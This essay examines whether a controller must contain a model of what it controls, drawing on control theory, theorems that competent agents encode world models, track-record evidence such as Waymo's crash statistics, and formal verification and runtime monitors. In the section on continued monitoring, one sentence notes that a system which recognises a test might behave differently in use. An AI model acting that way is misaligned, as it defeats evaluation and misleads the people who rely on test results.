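A thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 22 degrees and on when it falls to 20. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. The heater and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. When the heater is on, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 21 or 22. These beliefs are true, and each new reading updates them correctly.

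Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute to any good regulator beliefs about the process it controls. The proof does not require the controller to be simple or to see the whole process. But the beliefs depend on the observer as well as the machine, so a different observer could attribute different ones.

The attributed beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Under their theorem, it counts as having the unchanging belief that the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the attributed beliefs change with the evidence. Many simple robots fall in between, including Braitenberg vehicles, whose sensors drive their wheels more or less directly. Conant and Ashby had inferred that designers must start by building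 a model. Virgo and colleagues say their own theorem does not support that inference, because a regulator can satisfy the theorem with a model as trivial as the doorstop's.

The control reading is true, but only if a model doesn't have to contain information about how the process works. Neither result gives much support for requiring a machine to understand what it controls.

### The internal model principle

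Control engineers have a more specific result, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It concerns controllers that remove an error completely, and a short calculation shows how it works. Let x be the error, such as an aircraft's deviation from its set height, and let x′ be the rate at which x changes:

x′ = −x + u + d

The term −x makes the error shrink by itself, u is the controller's correction, and d is a disturbance, such as a steady downdraught. If d = 1 and there is no control, x settles at 1, where the pull back to zero balances the disturbance.

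Suppose a controller pushes against the error in proportion to its size, with u = −9x. The equation becomes x′ = −10x + 1, and the error settles at 0.1. A stronger controller with u = −99x would bring it down to 0.01, but no controller of this type can bring it to zero. Holding x at zero requires a constant u = −1 to cancel the disturbance, and a proportional controller's output is zero when x is zero.

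An integrator, the I term in a PID controller, solves this problem by adding up past error. Let u = −9x − w, where w′ = 16x. Starting from zero, the error rises to about 0.08 and then dies away, falling below 0.001 within three units of time. w climbs to 1, the size of the disturbance, and stays there.

The integrator works because its equation becomes w′ = 0 when the error is zero, so w keeps its value. A constant disturbance follows the same equation, d′ = 0. In this sense the controller contains a generator of constant disturbances, which it has set to the right level. If the disturbance instead grows steadily, with d = t, a single integrator leaves an error of 1/16, and removing it takes a second integrator. To cancel a regular oscillation, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. The internal model principle generalises this. A controller that eliminates the error, and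 keeps doing so when the process's characteristics shift slightly, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

This is a real requirement, and the model is in the machine whether or not an observer interprets it that way. But it is a model of the disturbance, not the aircraft. The integrator contains no information about wings or engines, and it needs to contain very little. If the aircraft became more stable, so that the term −x became −3x, the same controller would still bring the error to zero.

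The controller would fail if the effect of its corrections were reversed, as with the boiler that an electrician wired backwards. The equation would then be x′ = −x − u + d, and each correction would increase the error, which would grow without limit. The controller depends on the causal relation between its action and the process, but it cannot represent a change in that relation.

### The dispute over Watt's governor

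Philosophers have had a similar argument about James Watt's governor. The steam engine turns a vertical spindle that has two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

Tim van Gelder made this device his main example in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compared it with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of its arms does not represent the speed, because the two continually affect each other and correspond in a simple way only when the engine is running steadily. He proposed that much of cognition might work like this.

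William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the arm angle does represent the speed. The flywheel cannot work a valve directly, so the designer added the arms to put information about its speed into a form the valve linkage could use. On Bechtel's view, something is a representation if it stands in for something else and another part of the system uses it that way.

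Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, but this gives little support to the control reading, because the angle is only a measurement of the present speed. Nobody could predict from it alone how the engine would respond to a heavier load or a dirty valve. If a model has to support predictions, the governor remains a good counterexample to the claim that every controller needs a model.

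The governor also illustrates the internal model principle, because it has no integrator and its steady speed therefore changes with the load. For thin arms of length l hinged on the spindle's axis, the steady angle θ and the turning speed ω (in radians per second) satisfy cos θ = g/(lω²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 30 centimetres long, an angle of 45 degrees corresponds to about 65 turns of the spindle per minute and an angle of 40 degrees to about 62. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open and the arms have to hang lower, which happens only if the engine runs slightly slower. A mill owner could tolerate this small error, so the governor did not need an integrator, the model that would have removed it.

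### Adapting to changed conditions

According to the reliability reading, no machine stays reliable in unforeseen states without a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove something close to this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes a decision based on what it observes and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Outsiders can intervene on the world, for instance by forcing one variable to take a certain value. If the agent has a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for every such intervention and every random mixture of interventions, its policies determine a causal model of the variables that affect the payoff.

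The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a controller decides each evening whether to close a flood barrier. Closing it means a loss of 1 unit, and leaving it open when the river rises means a loss of 4, so closing is the better choice when the chance of a rise is above one in four. An experimenter wants to know how likely a rise is when an upstream reservoir is full, but she can observe only the barrier. She arranges a lottery in which the reservoir is filled with probability m and the river is otherwise kept from rising. The chance of a rise is then m times the unknown probability. If an optimal controller that knows about the lottery starts closing the barrier at m = 0.5, the unknown probability must be 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. By intervening on other variables in the same way, she can also work out which of them affect which.

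The model recovered from an optimal agent is exact, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. For imperfect agents, Richens and Everitt measure regret, which is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best policy's. When regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it, and the model may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

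This supports premise 2 of the argument for understanding better than anything in older control theory does, but the theorem has two important restrictions. It covers only changes to a given set of variables, and a surprise may involve a variable that nobody included. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision affects the payoff but not the state of the world that the payoff depends on. Closing the barrier meets this assumption because it limits the damage without changing the river. Neither a thermostat nor an autopilot meets it. A thermostat, for example, is meant to change the room's temperature.

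### Goals with many steps

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers agents that change the world by acting. It assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can see which one it is in. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions.

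The agent receives goals, which may consist of several sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The theorem assumes a maximum failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would.

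Richens and colleagues extract a transition probability by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button starts a pump with probability 0.7. The agent must press it ten times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most r starts or more than r starts. The chance of at most six starts is 35 per cent and of at most seven is 62 per cent, so an optimal agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7. Anyone who sees the switch can estimate the probability as 7/10. If δ were 0.5, the agent could make some poor choices when r is near 7, and the switch might come at 6, 7 or 8.

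They prove that, for a true transition probability P, an outsider can recover an estimate from the agent's policy alone with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An agent that manages goals 501 steps deep must contain a fairly accurate model, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. An error bound of 1.00 gives no information, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

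Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So the result may hold even when the theorem's assumption doesn't, at least in small worlds.

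This result does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy yields no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to identify the action most likely to work. If one button lights a lamp 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, it presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 50 and 10 per cent. Goals with several steps can require an agent to weigh one probability against another, and for that it needs the actual figures.

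### Rare events and changed worlds

The bound is least useful for rare events, which matter most to the argument for understanding. Suppose an action causes a dangerous fault once in a thousand times, so P = 0.001. For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound permits an error of about 0.0067, more than six times the true probability. So the agent's policy could be consistent with the fault never happening. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 would take goals more than 2,000 steps deep. Richens and colleagues note that agents don't need to learn transitions this unlikely.

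The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities stay the same. A backwards boiler or a damaged sensor changes them, so an agent's success at many goals before the change is little guarantee of success afterwards. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than handling new goals in the old one. If two features of the environment always occur together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

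Real controllers rarely see the full state of a process, and many AI systems choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate. They also require δ to be below 0.5, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, and an outsider would learn nothing from its choices. At P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the bound is about 0.12, against 0.07 without random choices. Cifuentes also shows that an outsider can recover the model even if the agent is good only at goals with two alternatives.

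The extension to partly hidden worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent has no deadline, so it can do as well as possible by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. It only has to know which of two results is more likely when it moves at random, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes suggests a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

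His result also requires that the agent's goals concern the real state of the world. An agent whose goals concern only its observations can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. In the Learjet accident, a controller whose only goal was to respond correctly to the damaged sensors' readings could have done so perfectly without a model of the runway. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the theorem applies to a controller trained on its sensor readings.

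### What a recoverable model leaves out

These theorems support a limited version of the reliability reading. Whatever its architecture, a controller that can handle a wide variety of long tasks must contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its world, and one that can adapt to a wide variety of interventions must also contain causal information.

This gives the justification reading only limited support, because the theorems assume that the agent is competent and infer the model from that. Someone who has only a record of good performance gains no independent evidence of understanding from them, since the evidence for the model is that same record. A supporter of track records could even welcome the result, because if broad competence guarantees a model, checking for competence may be enough.

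The controller itself may also be unable to access the model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could extract the transition probabilities from it by the same method. But the table could not explain why a pump had failed to start, so it would lack understanding.

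People could in principle extract the model and inspect it, and Richens and colleagues hope that this will make capable agents safer. Their small experimental world already has 2,000 possible transitions, and a process with 50 components has far too many to extract one by one. Richens and colleagues leave methods that would work at larger scales to future research.

None of the theorems implies that the controller can tell where its model stops being accurate, an ability Bieger and Thórisson ask of a trustworthy machine. The agent whose policy leaves out the one-in-a-thousand fault meets every condition of the 2025 theorem, but it may have no signal that anything is missing until the fault occurs.

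## The case for trusting a track record

Supporters of relying on a track record argue, roughly, that if good performance is the only evidence that a controller contains a model, people might as well rely on the performance. They consider a machine trustworthy if it has done the same task well for long enough, in conditions varied enough to resemble those it will face, and if people keep checking the results. People already rely in this way on things that understand nothing, and the best examples come from medicine.

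### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They use these drugs because patients who take them do better. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that only the treatment and chance differ between the groups. If the treated group does clearly better, the drug probably caused the improvement, and researchers can conclude this without knowing how the drug works.

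The philosopher Alex John London uses these cases to defend opaque medical AI. He adds that causal theories in medicine have often been worse guides than trials. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made a recurrence less likely, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancers and died more often than the comparison group. Between 2006 and 2015, about half of the drugs that reached the last stage of trials failed there, although researchers usually had some theory of why they should work.

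In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London also argues that professionals overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue actuarial methods. These methods calculate risks from statistics on past cases and often outperform the professionals. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its workings are easier to follow, some patients will be misdiagnosed who would have been diagnosed correctly by the more accurate one.

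Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference is enough to give designers a reason to build interpretable ones. That explains why a hospital might buy such a system, but it doesn't show that patients would do better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers the charge more directly by arguing that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. If so, the interpretable system could have the better track record, which is the test London wants to apply.

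The comparison with drugs is weaker for machines that control something, because doctors control the dose of lithium even though nobody fully understands the drug. The dose that helps is not far below the dose that poisons, so doctors measure the level in the patient's blood and adjust the prescription. They also know whom the trials enrolled, so they can judge whether a patient resembles those people. With an opaque algorithm, they may not know which facts about the patient led to its recommendation. In a review of the debate over explainable medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

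### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

Process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, gives this view a more general basis. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's good cup by luck.

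Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations. A large simulation takes far more steps than any person could follow, let alone check. They argue that researchers may still be justified in believing its results, provided that the simulation is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This is the computational reliabilism that Durán and Pozzi contrast with transparency. It is more demanding than Goldman's theory, under which a process only has to be reliable in fact. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking it reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

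- *verification and validation*, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- *robustness analysis*, which means checking whether models built in different ways give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

For Durán and Formanek, past performance supplies only some of the reasons to trust a machine. Anyone who thinks a long record is enough, regardless of what else people know, goes further than they do.

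*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the theory to medical AI and adds a restriction. An algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its results but doesn't by itself justify acting on them. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction but disagree about which risk to take.

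A controller has to act on its estimates. If it ran the baby's drip, it would have to give the antibiotics or withhold them. So before handing over control, people need reason to accept both its estimates and the way it weighs one risk against another. A record of control is better evidence for this than a record of predictions, because the outcomes reflect both. People still have to agree on which outcomes are good.

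Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem, the difficulty of saying which process a track record belongs to. Suppose a driverless car makes a million trips and fails on 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Only 1,000 of the trips were in fog, but 50 of the failures happened on those. The car therefore fails on one trip in 20 in fog and about one in 20,000 otherwise. All three figures are correct, but a passenger setting out on a foggy morning needs the one for fog, and nobody would look for it in the record without suspecting that fog matters.

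### How long is long enough

Suppose that a machine has the same small chance p of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent. A trial could be a mile, an hour or an emergency shutdown. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each use, and each use is independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5 per cent when n = ln 20 / p, or about 3/p. If the true failure rate were p or higher, a run this long without a failure would happen at most one time in 20. Statisticians describe this as 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p. For example, if a shutdown system works 3,000 times without a failure, we can have 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000.

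Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They would have to do so without a death, and each death would raise the required mileage.

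| Deaths observed | Miles needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even then, the record would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent requires a record of about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred.

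Aviation sets a far stricter standard. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is one in a billion per hour of flight. The rule then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such a rate for software. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written versions of a program side by side and multiplying their small chances of failure. Experiments had shown that programmers working separately still tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

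Airline fleets eventually accumulate billions of hours, but only by flying with passengers on board. Where one failure kills hundreds of people, a track record therefore can't justify the first passenger flight, though it can later confirm that relying on the system was justified.

### What the assessor knew beforehand

People seldom judge a machine by its record alone. They may know how carefully its makers worked, or how similar products have done. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much difference such knowledge could make, using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Take an assessor who begins with no view, in the sense that she counts every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the machine will get through another t hours is

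t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, this method gives a 91 per cent chance of no failure in the next 100 hours, 50 per cent for the next 1,000, and about one in a million for the next billion. A record supports predictions over roughly its own length, and not much further. An assessor could be confident of a billion hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test only if they had been almost certain of it before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence about software could justify such certainty.

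For more modest targets, prior knowledge can help a good deal. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers later worked on, allows an assessor to use it without claiming more than she believes. Suppose that, having seen a car's design reviews and simulations, she is 90 per cent sure that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Many probability distributions fit that one statement, and the method takes the one that gives the least favourable answer. Here it puts 90 per cent on exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10 per cent on a rate just above the human one. If p is the human rate and ε is a tenth of it, then after n miles without a death the odds that the car is at least as safe as people are

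9 · e^((p − ε)n)

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 76 million miles. If she had been only 50 per cent sure at the start, reaching them would take 300 million. The difference of 224 million miles comes entirely from the reviews and simulations, so the result depends on their quality. After a death, the least favourable distribution would put her 90 per cent on a rate of zero, which the death has ruled out. She would then have no confidence at all unless she could also defend a lowest plausible rate.

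### Waymo's record

The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes a record of its driving without anyone at the wheel. In June, Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million such miles, driven up to the end of March. The company has since updated the total on its website to 271 million miles up to the end of June, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

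Waymo calculates that over that distance its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, a difference of 357. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and 78 airbag crashes where human drivers would have had about 435. The June report also gave 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury. All the comparisons include crashes that were the other driver's fault, so they don't depend on judgements about blame.

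Three crashes is a small number, and chance could have made it one or seven. If the human figure of 58 is exact, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85 to 99 per cent. For airbag crashes, it is 78 to 86 per cent. Uncertainty about the human figures would widen both intervals, but probably not enough to eliminate reductions this large. The estimate for serious crashes has also changed little as the miles accumulated. Waymo had reported a reduction of 92 per cent at 170 million miles.

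An earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo says the paper found substantial reductions in crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people without a vehicle around them. Minor bumps are harder to compare. In 45 per cent of the crashes Waymo reported to the regulator, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour, and the company does not think it can estimate the human rate for such crashes with much confidence. Since June 2025 its website has focused on the most severe outcomes.

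The human average in the comparison includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo would beat a sober, alert driver in a new car. Waymo has also taken its human benchmarks from surface streets, not motorways. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo makes the comparison itself, using its own mileage figures. But the crash data come from reports to the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the miles, crash identifiers and human benchmarks (Waymo, 2025), so outsiders can redo the arithmetic. Independent researchers with access to the mileage logs could resolve more of these doubts than another 100 million miles of driving would.

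The category of serious crashes combines deaths with injuries, so whether the record is long enough to judge deaths is a separate question. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, and with one death it would need to reach 435 million. Their rate covers the whole country and every type of road, so the correct rate for these five areas may be higher or lower. Estimating Waymo's own death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 40 years at 4 million miles a week, and longer if the cars are safer than people.

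Cars that cause so few serious injuries probably also cause few deaths, since people tend to die in the same kinds of crash that injure them. But this inference depends on an assumption about what causes deaths, which the record does not establish. A software fault could in principle cause a rare kind of crash that is nearly always fatal.

### A record made under a different policy

Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But in the records, patients with asthma died less often than patients without it. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

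An accurate model could still do harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital treats all its asthma patients in intensive care, where 5 per cent die, and that 20 per cent would die without it. Of its other patients, 11 per cent die under ordinary care. A model trained on the hospital's records gives asthma patients a 5 per cent risk of death. When researchers test it on more of the hospital's patients, 5 per cent of those with asthma do die, so its record on asthma is perfect. The hospital then uses the model to decide on care and sends home everyone with a risk below 8 per cent. About 200 of every 1,000 asthma patients now die, up from 50.

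The model failed because using it changed what it was predicting. Its record covered only patients whose doctors treated asthma as an emergency, so it couldn't show how patients would fare if doctors stopped. The team on the original project chose a less accurate model whose workings they could read and correct.

London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was all the records could show. On this view, the mistake would be to use it for a different decision, and hospitals should restrict each system to the decisions for which somebody has tested it. This seems right, but it supports the case for track records less than it might appear to. To see that the two decisions differ, someone has to know that asthma patients survived because they received intensive care, and that is causal knowledge. A hospital without it could discover the error by running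 a randomised trial, in which the model decides for some patients and doctors decide for others, but only after some asthma patients had died at home.

Driverless taxis avoid this problem in its basic form. Waymo's cars did the driving themselves during those 271 million miles, so the record comes from the same policy the company proposes to keep using. A weaker version of the problem could still arise if driverless cars became common. People might learn that the cars always give way and start stepping out in front of them, and the old record would then come from streets where pedestrians behaved differently.

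### When the machine or its world changes

Strictly speaking, a new version of the software is a new machine with no record. If a company's cars cover 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's pace, and it releases a new version every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the version's death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 11 times the human rate.

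Applying an old track record to updated software requires knowledge that the record doesn't contain. Most updates change little, so it is reasonable to think that most of the old evidence should carry over. But this requires someone to know which parts of the software a change can affect, which is hard to establish for a neural network after retraining. Engineers can also reasonably replay recorded trips in simulation and look for places where the new version acts differently, provided the simulation correctly predicts how other road users would have responded.

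A machine's surroundings can change even when the machine does not. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that rates the severity of patients' cancers. A toxic factory has made severe cancers common in one postcode, so the algorithm correctly rates unclear scans from patients there as severe. Five years after the factory closes, the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still rates those scans as severe, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The patients would have been fine without surgery, but each recovery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin's mechanism, change as they take in new data.

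Their example suggests that continued checking may not catch every change. Monitoring works well when errors are visible, as crashes are, and when the machine behaves in use as it did in testing. A system that can recognise a test might behave differently in use. Monitoring also works badly when the machine's action hides the evidence that the action was unnecessary.

The arithmetic also assumes that trials are independent, and for a fleet they may not be. A thousand cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. If a major earthquake strikes a city once in 30 years, doubling the number of cars doubles the miles but doesn't add any earthquakes, so 271 million miles driven over a few years may include only one or none. A company could restrict the operating domain by keeping its cars off the road after an earthquake starts, but it can't claim that the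 record covers earthquakes.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has raised a related objection to reliabilism. He argues that an error can be too rare to affect a machine's success rate, yet so serious that people should stop considering the machine reliable. Durán (2025) discusses this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, using the example of Ariane 5, a European rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked on every flight of the earlier Ariane 4. One module converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different flight path, on which the value exceeded that limit.

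Durán answers that such errors happen when the grounds for calling a system reliable are inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, evidence that software can recognise uncovered faces is inadequate once people start wearing surgical masks. He wants to attach conditions to claims of reliability, so that people suspend or revise those claims when circumstances change. If an error looks like a one-off, he suggests running the program again under similar conditions, since an error that comes back is probably systematic.

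This defends reliabilism but weakens the idea that a record is enough. Nobody could have rerun the Ariane 5 launch, and no number of Ariane 4 flights would have exposed the fault. To find it, someone had to know that the module depended on a velocity limit and that the new rocket would exceed it. Durán notes that formal verification of the module would have detected the error before launch, though engineers would first have had to supply Ariane 5's expected velocity.

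## The case for trusting formal proof

An attempt to prove Ariane 5's guidance module safe would have exposed its fault before launch, and the module would not have needed to understand anything about flight. Supporters of formal verification want such proofs for much more capable controllers. They hold that people can rely on a machine with no understanding and no track record if someone has proved that it will do what they need.

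### A proof about a braking car

Suppose a car must never hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. The specification is that the gap between the car and the obstacle never falls below zero. The proof also needs a model of the car and the road, because the controller's program doesn't determine how quickly a car slows down. Let the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, during which the car keeps its speed v, and then slow the car by at least 5 m/s². The controller measures the gap and the speed correctly, and it brakes fully as soon as the gap shrinks to

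0.5v + v²/(2 × 5)

The proof takes a few lines. Before the brakes act, the car travels 0.5v. After that it slows by at least 5 m/s², so it travels at most another v²/10 before it stops. The controller brakes when the gap equals the sum of these distances, so the car stops in time. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the controller brakes 10 + 40 = 50 metres from the obstacle.

The proof covers every speed and every gap, including combinations that no car has ever driven, which no amount of testing could do. The controller compares two numbers and has no information about tyres or roads.

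If ice cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 10 + 100 = 110 metres to stop, but the controller still waits until the gap is 50 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. The proof is still correct. It established that the car stops in time if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², and on ice they don't, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Engineers could assume a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² in the formula instead of 5. The car would then start braking 110 metres before every obstacle, even on a dry road, and would still crash on wet ice that allowed only 1 m/s², where it needs 210 metres. They could also fit a sensor that measures grip, but the proof would then depend on the sensor's accuracy.

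The specification can also be wrong. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies this one. So does a car that brakes as hard as it can for a plastic bag while a lorry is close behind, because the specification covers only what is in front.

### Barrier certificates

The braking car is simple enough for an engineer to calculate its whole path. Most processes aren't, and an aircraft in gusty wind can follow infinitely many paths. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced a method in 2004 that avoids calculating any of them. They look for a *barrier certificate*, a function B that gives each state of the process a number and meets three conditions:

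- B is zero or less in every state in which the process may start;
- B is greater than zero in every unsafe state;
- B never increases while the process runs.

If such a function exists, the process can't reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise above zero on the way.

For the car, once the brakes have taken hold, a suitable function is B = v²/10 − d, the distance the car needs to stop minus the gap d. If the car slows at a rate a, B changes at the rate v(1 − a/5), which is zero or negative whenever a is at least 5. On ice, with a = 2, the rate is 0.6v. At 20 m/s, B rises at 12 metres per second, so the certificate is no longer valid.

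Finding a barrier certificate can be hard, but checking one only requires verifying the three conditions. A neural network can therefore propose a certificate that nobody could have worked out by hand, and the network doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as the separate program that checks the certificate is.

### A simple controller in reserve

Nobody could prove in a few lines that a neural network will drive safely through a city. Lui Sha suggested a way round this problem in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the process as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring it back to safety. When the process is about to leave those recoverable states, a monitor gives control to the simple controller. This architecture is the standard form of runtime assurance. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated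 new flight control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

Suppose a neural network drives the car, the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². In the worst case, a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerates fully until the next check, covering about 2 metres and reaching 20.3 m/s. It then needs another 51.4 metres to stop. So the monitor lets the network continue only if the gap is at least 53.4 metres, and otherwise it brakes. The car then never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever commands the network gives.

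This guarantee requires no knowledge of what the network has learned, but it relies on the same model of the brakes, so the monitor would also act too late on ice.

### Proofs about neural networks

A monitor needs a short formula for danger, and where nobody has one, engineers may want a proof about the network itself. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs "clear of conflict" or one of four turns.

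Katz and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One of their rules was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 internal units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on. If we know which of the two each unit is doing, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Their program avoided checking most of these by settling a unit's case only when it had to. They proved that networks obeyed several rules and found inputs on which a network broke another.

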